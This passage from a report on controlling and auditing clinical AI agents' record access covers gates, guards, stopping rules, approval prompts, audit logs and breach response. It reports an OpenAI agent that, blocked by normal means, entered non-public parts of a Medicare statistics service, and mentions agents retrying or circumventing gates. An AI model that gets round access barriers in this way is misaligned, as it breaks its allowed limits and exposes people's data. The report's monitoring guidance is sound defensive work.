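These results are an upper bound on how well such gates can perform, because the gates were given either the labels or the criterion behind them. The investigators labelled a task as needing no identifiers if clinical and laboratory data were enough to complete it, and the instructions to both models contained the same criterion. The fixed rule used the labels themselves, so its perfect score was guaranteed.

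The nine tasks also fitted the rule neatly, but real requests often don't. For example, "Check her potassium and ring her daughter if it's above 6" is both a clinical task and a contact task. A gate given only a general policy would have to classify the telephone number as necessary and the passport number as unnecessary, and the experiment doesn't show how often it would do this correctly.

Lee and colleagues tested needed calls only with plain and urgent requests, so it is unknown how often the gates would block a needed lookup when the user also claimed prior approval. They didn't test whether an agent would retry a blocked call or find a way around the gate, or whether instructions hidden in a record could mislead it. All the proposed calls came from one model.

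A hospital can get more realistic figures from the paired tasks in its canary test. Clinicians would label the calls, and the gate would use only the policy it will have in normal use.

### What a gate costs, and who else sees the request

If the software already has the task type, for instance because a clinician clicked "Stage kidney disease" in a menu, the fixed rule is the best choice because it needs no extra model call and sends no data anywhere. If clinicians type their requests freely, a classifier has to label each request first, and its errors will cause errors in the gate. A classifier that mislabelled 2% of requests in each direction would block about 180 of the 9,000 needed calls in the example, more than either of the models did.

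A model-based gate can handle free text, but it adds a model call to each tool call it checks. At the price and speed assumed for the diabetes traces, a check that reads 3,000 tokens would cost about 1.2 cents and take four seconds. Checking both calls in the short trace would increase the wait from 12 seconds to 20. It makes sense to let ordinary laboratory searches through unchecked and check only the calls that could expose sensitive data or change something.

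If the gate uses another company's model, that second company also sees the request. The gate in the experiment received no identifiers from the tool, but a doctor's request might well include the patient's name, and the agent's reasoning might repeat what it has just read in a psychiatric note. A gate meant to protect privacy could then expose that note to the second company. The hospital would need a contract with that company, or it could run the gate on its own machines. It could also withhold the agent's reasoning from the gate, though this might lead to more errors.

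Lee and colleagues recommend letting users override a blocked call and logging their confirmation, because people who can't override a block may look for ways around it. For example, a receptionist who can't get an insurance number through the agent might ask a colleague with wider access to look it up.

### Checks that make calls of their own

Some checks need to read the record, so they can increase the number of calls. Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, built a benchmark that deliberately makes tools fail and a guard that tries to correct the resulting errors. The failures include outdated results, data from the wrong patient, and orders that time out without confirmation. The guard, MedGuard, sits between the agent and its tools. After a search, it checks the patient and the test code against the original source. Before it creates an order, it looks for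 equivalent orders in the record, then looks again if the server's reply is unclear.

MedGuard can prevent duplicate orders after a timeout, though it doesn't judge whether a call is necessary. When an order times out, the agent can't tell whether the server created it, so retrying may create a duplicate. In 60 cases where the server had created the order, Qwen3-8B made 51 duplicates when it simply retried and none with MedGuard.

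The matched experiment ran four small open models on the same tasks with and without MedGuard. With MedGuard, tool calls rose for all four models, but token use fell by 18% to 37%. The pattern was the same in a version that limited every run to 12 calls, where Qwen3.5-9B's calls rose from 2.7 to 3.3 per task and its tokens fell from 8,474 to 4,383. Token use probably fell because MedGuard makes its extra calls outside the model's context and prevents several rounds of failed attempts.

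The token savings didn't recur in a test with 100 questions about other hospital records. Calls rose again for all four models, and tokens rose slightly for three. A hospital that installs such a guard should count the guard's calls separately from the agent's, or the agent will seem more wasteful than before.

Checks can also cause tasks to fail. On one set of tasks, MedGuard reduced Qwen3.5-9B's successes from 481 to 297 out of 732. Judging by the logs, this probably happened because the guard replaced detailed error messages with a generic one, so the model had no information about what was wrong and kept repeating the same invalid request. A check that blocks a call should therefore return the reason, for example "this task does not include contact details", so that the agent can continue without them.

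MedGuard's protection against duplicates also depends on immediate access to new entries. When Zhan and colleagues hid a newly created order from the guard's next check, none of the four models completed any of the 60 test cases.

### Stopping an agent that repeats itself

A limit on repeated calls needs no judgement about what the task requires. In PhysicianBench, Liu and colleagues end a run if any of these things happens:

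- The same tool returns the same error five times in a row.
- The agent makes the same call, with the same result, five times in a row.
- The agent repeats the same group of calls five times within ten steps.
- Fifteen steps pass without a new call.
- The run reaches 100 steps.

These rules catch an agent that is stuck, but not one that reads too widely. The long diabetes trace would pass all of them because its seven calls are different. A search also counts as new if its date range changes slightly. The second rule would correctly allow repeated potassium checks on an unstable patient as long as the results kept changing.

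Repeated reads can easily get through. In one published run on a case of adrenal insufficiency, Claude Opus 4.6 requested 50 laboratory results, including cortisol and sodium, then searched for those two separately and received the same values. The software may be part of the cause. It cuts off any result after 10,000 characters and returns a message suggesting a narrower search, so the model may not have seen every value the first time. The system prompt also includes an instruction to be thorough and retrieve all relevant data. A hospital that copied this prompt along with the stopping rules would encourage the behaviour it wanted to limit.

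Five repeats is a reasonable limit for reads but far too high for orders. Software should stop a second identical order and check whether the first one exists. If a limit ends a run early, the agent should give the doctor what it has found and say that it stopped, because a partial search can easily be mistaken for a complete one.

### When to ask a person

A clinician can notice things that no rule covers, but only if they read the request. Knorr and colleagues call for human verification, and Zhan and colleagues don't claim that MedGuard can authorise clinical actions without oversight. Neither paper tested how well people check requests. The 84% acceptance rate for AI drafts at Providence and the older studies of alert fatigue give some reason to doubt that people check carefully, although drafts and alerts aren't the same as requests to open a record.

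The number of prompts makes careful review harder. At ten seconds each, the 40 to 132 daily prompts estimated earlier for Scout would take 7 to 22 minutes to read in total, which is manageable across a hospital. Boredom is a greater problem, because if only one prompt in fifty concerns an unneeded call, clinicians will soon learn to approve requests without reading them.

A hospital can measure how well staff catch unneeded calls by mixing unneeded requests into the approval prompts in its test environment. If staff approve 30 of 40 planted requests, they catch only about a quarter of unneeded calls, and their approval shouldn't be the main safeguard.

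Approval is most useful for rare actions that are hard to undo, and for decisions where the clinician knows something the software doesn't.

| Proposed action | Check before it runs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read data on the task's list | Permissions only | Common, and a prompt would add little |
| Look up an identifier | Fixed rule, or a gate for free-text requests | The task type usually settles it |
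| Open sensitive notes outside the list | The requesting clinician | Nobody can undo the exposure, and the clinician may already know the answer |
| Order a test, prescribe, or add a diagnosis | The responsible clinician, every time | Other people will act on it |
| Repeat an order after an error | Software looks for the first order, then the clinician decides | The first order may already exist |
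| Send patient data to a new outside service | The privacy office, in advance | It needs a contract, which a doctor can't judge during a visit |

The wording of the approval prompt also affects whether a doctor catches an unnecessary call. "Approve ServiceRequest?" gives a busy doctor no reason to refuse, while "Order another HbA1c? The last one was 6.9%, six weeks ago" includes the recent result that would justify refusing.

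## Logging, reviewing and responding to unneeded access

None of the checks described so far stops every unneeded read. Ordinary searches don't require approval, and a hurried doctor may approve a search of sensitive notes that the task didn't need. The hospital can find these reads afterwards only if it has logged them and somebody examines the log.

Section 164.312(b) of HIPAA's Security Rule requires hospitals to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that hold electronic PHI. Section 164.308 also requires them to review audit logs and access reports regularly. Neither requirement has an exception for treatment. But the rule doesn't specify what a log entry must contain, so a hospital could technically comply with a log that has too little detail to show whether a read was necessary.

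### What an entry has to contain

FHIR has a record type for this purpose, the AuditEvent. In an AuditEvent, "agent" means any person or program that took part in the event, not only an AI agent. The table shows an example for step 3 of the long diabetes trace, in which the AI agent opened all of the patient's clinical notes. The details are invented, and the element names come from FHIR release 5.

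| What the reviewer needs to know | AuditEvent element | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which software made the call | `agent.who`, linked to a Device record | Chart assistant, instance 3, with its model and prompt versions |
| Who is responsible | A second `agent.who`, with `requestor` set to true | Dr Okafor, outpatient clinic |
| Which patient | `patient` | Internal key 48213 |
| Which records, over what period | `entity.query` | All DocumentReferences, no category or date limit |
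| For which task | `basedOn`, linked to a Task record | Diabetes review |
| For what purpose | `authorization` | Treatment |
| When | `recorded` | 14 October 2026, 09:42:17 |
| With what result | `outcome` and `entity.detail` | Success; 212 notes returned, 9 of them psychiatric |

The task and the query let a reviewer see that the agent fetched 212 notes when a diabetes review needs HbA1c results and current medicines. Without them, this entry would look harmless, since a doctor's software opened her own patient's chart for treatment. The purpose alone is nearly useless because "treatment" covers almost everything a clinic does. Many US systems still use release 4, which has no separate elements for the patient or the task, so hospitals using it have to list both as entities.

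Each log entry should give the number and type of records returned but leave out their content, or the log becomes another copy of the psychiatric notes. Even the text of a query can reveal a diagnosis, so the log needs its own access limits. The log should also include calls that the server refused. If the agent went beyond its list, the entry should link to the reason the agent recorded beforehand.

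### Why simpler logs fall short

Software often connects to a record system through one shared service account. At Duke's volume, the log would show a single user performing about 220 tasks a day, and a reviewer couldn't tell which clinician had requested each one. An employee could have the agent summarise a neighbour's chart without the employee's name appearing in the log. HIPAA also requires a unique name or number for each user. If the agent instead ran under the doctor's own login, the log would attribute 212 opened notes to a doctor who may have read none of them.

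A conversation log contains the request and the answer but may omit the tool calls in between. Without those calls, it won't show records that the model opened but didn't mention, and it can include a source that the model cited but never opened.

A developer's trace includes the calls, but a hospital may delete it early or switch it off for privacy, as the Boston team did. The EHR's audit log also has gaps. Keio's tools read from a copy of the hospital's data, so their reads wouldn't normally appear in the original system's log. A hospital with a similar design has to log reads at the tool server or the copy.

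### A proposal for EU test environments

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox by 2 August 2027. In these supervised environments, companies and hospitals can test an AI system before its release. *Rethinking Health Care Regulatory Sandboxes Under the European Union AI Act* (Flores Ceballos, Cagigas Villar and López Tejerina, 2026) proposes that each time an agent opens a clinical record in a sandbox, the log should link the access to a defined purpose, an identifiable nonhuman identity and a responsible human or organisation.

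Their example is an agent that coordinates follow-up care after a patient leaves hospital. It could open appointment schedules, referral information and pending test results. During the test, supervisors would check that it opened nothing else, that the log contained every access and that a human supervisor remained responsible. Opening unrelated or unnecessary records would lead to the same kind of review as unjustified access by staff.

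The proposal is an opinion article that reports no trial and has no legal force. It would be useful only if each purpose were as narrow as the one in the example, and even then the permitted records might need finer limits. If a biopsy result is pending, the agent needs to know when it is due and which doctor should receive it, but probably not why the surgeon suspected cancer.

It would be better to name a person as the responsible party than an organisation, because a reviewer may need to ask someone why the agent opened a psychiatric note. That person should be the clinician who made the request or, for runs that nobody requested, such as overnight chart preparation, the person who maintains the agent.

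### A review procedure

With entries like the one in the table, most of the review can run automatically.

1. Every day, software compares each access with the list for its task and flags anything outside it. For open-ended tasks, it flags reads for which the agent gave no reason.
2. A reviewer takes a random sample of the tasks that raised no flag. This can catch a list that is too wide, or a classifier that gave a request the wrong task label.
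3. Software looks for identical searches that returned identical results, and for runs that fetched far more records than is usual for the task. It also flags any session that touched a second patient without a reason.
4. The reviewer asks the requesting clinician about doubtful cases, records a decision and passes the cause to whoever can fix it.

If 1% of the unflagged tasks contain an unneeded read, a random sample of 300, or ten a day for a month, has about a 95% chance of including at least one such task. If the software also flags 5% of Scout's daily volume, or 11 tasks, and each review takes five minutes, the 21 daily reviews take about an hour and three-quarters. A hospital that can't spare the time could limit the daily review to sensitive records and outgoing data, and check the rest weekly.

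The easiest way to judge whether an agent read too many notes is to compare the run with other runs of the same task. Fetching 200 notes may be normal for a discharge summary after a long stay, but it is unusual for staging kidney disease. A single threshold for all tasks would flag the discharge summaries every day and miss a kidney staging run that fetched 50 notes.

### What changes when the reader is software

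Hospitals have long monitored logs for staff who look up neighbours, colleagues or celebrities. In *Using statistical and machine learning to help institutions detect suspicious access to electronic health records*, Boxwala, Kim and colleagues (2011) trained models on 1,291 accesses that privacy officers had labelled as suspicious or appropriate. Given one of each, the better model ranked the suspicious access higher 95% of the time. It also caught 79% of 58 separately confirmed violations, while the baseline method caught none of the 58.

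Even so, most alerts from such a detector would be false, because violations are rare. Suppose that one access in 10,000 is improper, and that the detector catches 79% of those but wrongly flags 5% of proper accesses. The violation rate and the 5% are invented. In a million accesses, the detector would find 79 violations and raise nearly 50,000 false alarms, or about 630 for every violation it found.

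*Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) describes software that looks for a reason for each access elsewhere in the hospital's data, such as an appointment between the doctor and the patient. The software found a reason for more than 94% of accesses in a log from the University of Michigan Health System. Flagging every unexplained access could still produce up to 60,000 alerts per million accesses, and many would probably concern legitimate work that the data doesn't otherwise record.

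Neither method fits agents well. Both check whether the user had a reason to open this patient's record, and in the diabetes example the doctor plainly did. The problem there is that the agent opened more of that patient's chart than it needed. Some warning signs that work for human users are also uninformative for agents. A privacy officer would worry about a nurse who opened 200 notes at three in the morning, but an agent preparing charts overnight might do so every night.

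On the other hand, the hospital can know what task an agent is doing, which it rarely knows for a member of staff. Unneeded reads by agents may also be far more common than snooping, which would make alerts more reliable. If 11 of 220 daily tasks included an unneeded read, a detector with the same assumed error rates would catch about nine of them and raise about ten false alarms, so nearly half of its alerts would be correct.

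Follow-up also differs between staff and agents. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access to Protected Health Information* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) covers 444 employees who had opened records without authorisation. Of those warned by email, 2% did it again, compared with 40% of the others. A warning has no effect on an agent unless the hospital changes its prompt, tools or permissions, but one such change then applies to every session. A fault in one saved prompt template can likewise cause dozens of unneeded reads, which the reviewer should treat as a single problem.

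### When the log itself has gaps

These measures assume that every read is logged. In 2026, Epic found that certain configurations of its patient portal, MyChart, could let someone view patient records without the access appearing in the audit trail, according to PYMNTS's *Epic’s AI Security Test Exposes Untraceable Patient Data Access*. Epic found the flaw by testing its own software with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity skills. Because Epic had ordered the test, this wasn't a case of an agent reading more than it should.

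Epic's chief executive, Judy Faulkner, disclosed the problem in September. *Epic Turns To AI To Patch Security Flaws In Health Records System* (Hook, 2026) reports that Epic paused some product development to install fixes, and that the test didn't establish whether an intruder could also have changed records. Faulkner said the pause covered hundreds of projects and the security work would take about six more weeks, according to Infobae's *Una IA de Anthropic descubre fallas en un sistema de salud* (2026). A day later, a spokeswoman said the development schedule hadn't changed since August. Coverage up to 9 October doesn't identify the affected configurations or report that the fixes were complete.

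Neither Faulkner nor the company has claimed that an attack or leak occurred. This is only partly reassuring, because anyone who had used the flaw would not appear in the log that investigators would check first.

A hospital can test its log much as it tests an agent with canaries. In the test environment, staff open known records by every route, including the portal and the agent's connection, and check that each read produces an entry. In daily use, software can compare the tool server's count of reads with the EHR's. If the tool server logged 880 reads and the EHR logged 871, someone has to explain the difference of nine.

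The agent also shouldn't be able to change or delete the log. The Dutch outlet ICT&health describes Asymmetric Security's investigation of agents that had probed public websites. In several cases, activity logs had reportedly disappeared or become inaccessible, and there wasn't enough public evidence to tell whether the agents had seen sensitive data.

### The Medicare statistics incident

A complete log doesn't help much if weeks pass before anyone reads it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was looking for per-person government spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’*. When it couldn't get the figures by normal means, it entered non-public parts of a statistics service run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance.

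An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Whiteman, Gold and Saltman (*‘Extreme concern’ over first known AI hack of a government system*) that this was an internal evaluation at the company, not a hospital deployment. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The Australian government said the service had no link to claims, payments or individual patients' data.

The most detailed timeline comes from documents released to the Australian parliament in late November. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent entered the service on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented this by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. Another 29 days later, on 10 September, OpenAI emailed a mailbox for public tip-offs. Staff at the responsible agency saw the email about a day and a half later and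 confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office was told nine days after the email.

Later reports haven't changed the finding about patient records, but they conflict on whether the agent accessed credentials. OpenAI's email said there was no evidence that it had, while ICT&health lists login details among the material it retrieved. In October, OpenAI told a parliamentary committee that it now monitors its models in real time during tests. It said this monitoring let it notify the state of New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). On 10 November, the Australian government accepted every recommendation of its review, including mandatory reporting of such incidents, and announced an AI regulator. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator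 after OpenAI breach* reports that the government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

A hospital's agent usually has far fewer tools, so the incident is weak evidence of how often one would get past a barrier. When the agent in the incident couldn't get access one way, it tried another. In a hospital log, this would appear as a refused call followed by a request for the same data through a different tool. That sequence should trigger an immediate alert, since the monthly sample could easily miss it. The hospital should also give each vendor the name and telephone number of someone who will act on a warning the same day.

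### What hospitals have published

Neither event involved a clinical agent opening records it didn't need, and no hospital appears to have published how often this happens. Even the detailed accounts from Duke and Boston don't include a count of unneeded reads of permitted records.

More agents are gaining access to patient records. TechTarget's *Athenahealth, Claude team up to let patients query their EHR data* describes a connector that patients can use to let Claude read their test results, medicines and visit history. Patients choose what to share and can withdraw access at any time, but the article gives no figures on how much of a record Claude opens to answer a typical question.

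The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that unneeded reads are rare. A hospital that doesn't log the task can't count them, and a hospital that logs it has little reason to publish an embarrassing number. Even a simple figure would help, such as the share of reviewed tasks with a read outside the list, broken down by type of record.

### Responding to a finding

Suppose a reviewer finds that for three weeks the agent has been sending patients' names and record numbers to the outside guideline service, as in step 6 of the diabetes trace.

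The hospital should first suspend access, but no more than necessary. In this case, it can switch off the guideline tool and leave the agent running. If an agent was opening other patients' charts, the hospital should revoke its credentials. Signing the user out may not end the agent's access if its token has the `offline_access` scope. Staff should also stop any automatic deletion of logs and traces, which they will need for the next step.

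They then find out what the agent read and where that information went. If 5% of Scout's 220 daily tasks used the guideline service, there would be about 230 queries to check after three weeks. The log shows which patients the queries concerned. The hospital asks the service's provider what data it stored and whether it will delete them, and searches the agent's memory, the session traces and the chart for further copies. If the agent also read psychiatric notes in those sessions, staff need to check whether the queries included anything from them.

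Next, the privacy office assesses whether it has to notify anyone. Under HIPAA, an impermissible disclosure counts as a breach unless the hospital can demonstrate a low probability that the information was compromised. The assessment covers what the information was, who received it, whether anyone acquired or viewed it, and how far the hospital has reduced the risk. The hospital might not have to notify anyone if a name and record number went to a service that kept nothing, but it probably would if the query also included a psychiatric diagnosis and was stored by a company that had no contract with the hospital.

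If the unneeded access is a breach under HIPAA, the hospital must tell the patients without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering it. A breach counts as discovered once the hospital would have known about it with reasonable diligence, so the 60 days can start before anyone reads the log. The GDPR is stricter about notifying the regulator, which a hospital must do within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

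HIPAA often won't require notification for unneeded reads that stayed within the hospital's systems, particularly if the doctor was entitled to see the whole chart. The reviewer should still record them, because a patient may ask who opened their notes and why.

Finally, the hospital corrects whatever was at fault. In this case, the task list should state what a guideline query may contain, and the tool should accept nothing else. Staff then add one of the faulty requests to the canary test and switch the tool back on once the agent passes.
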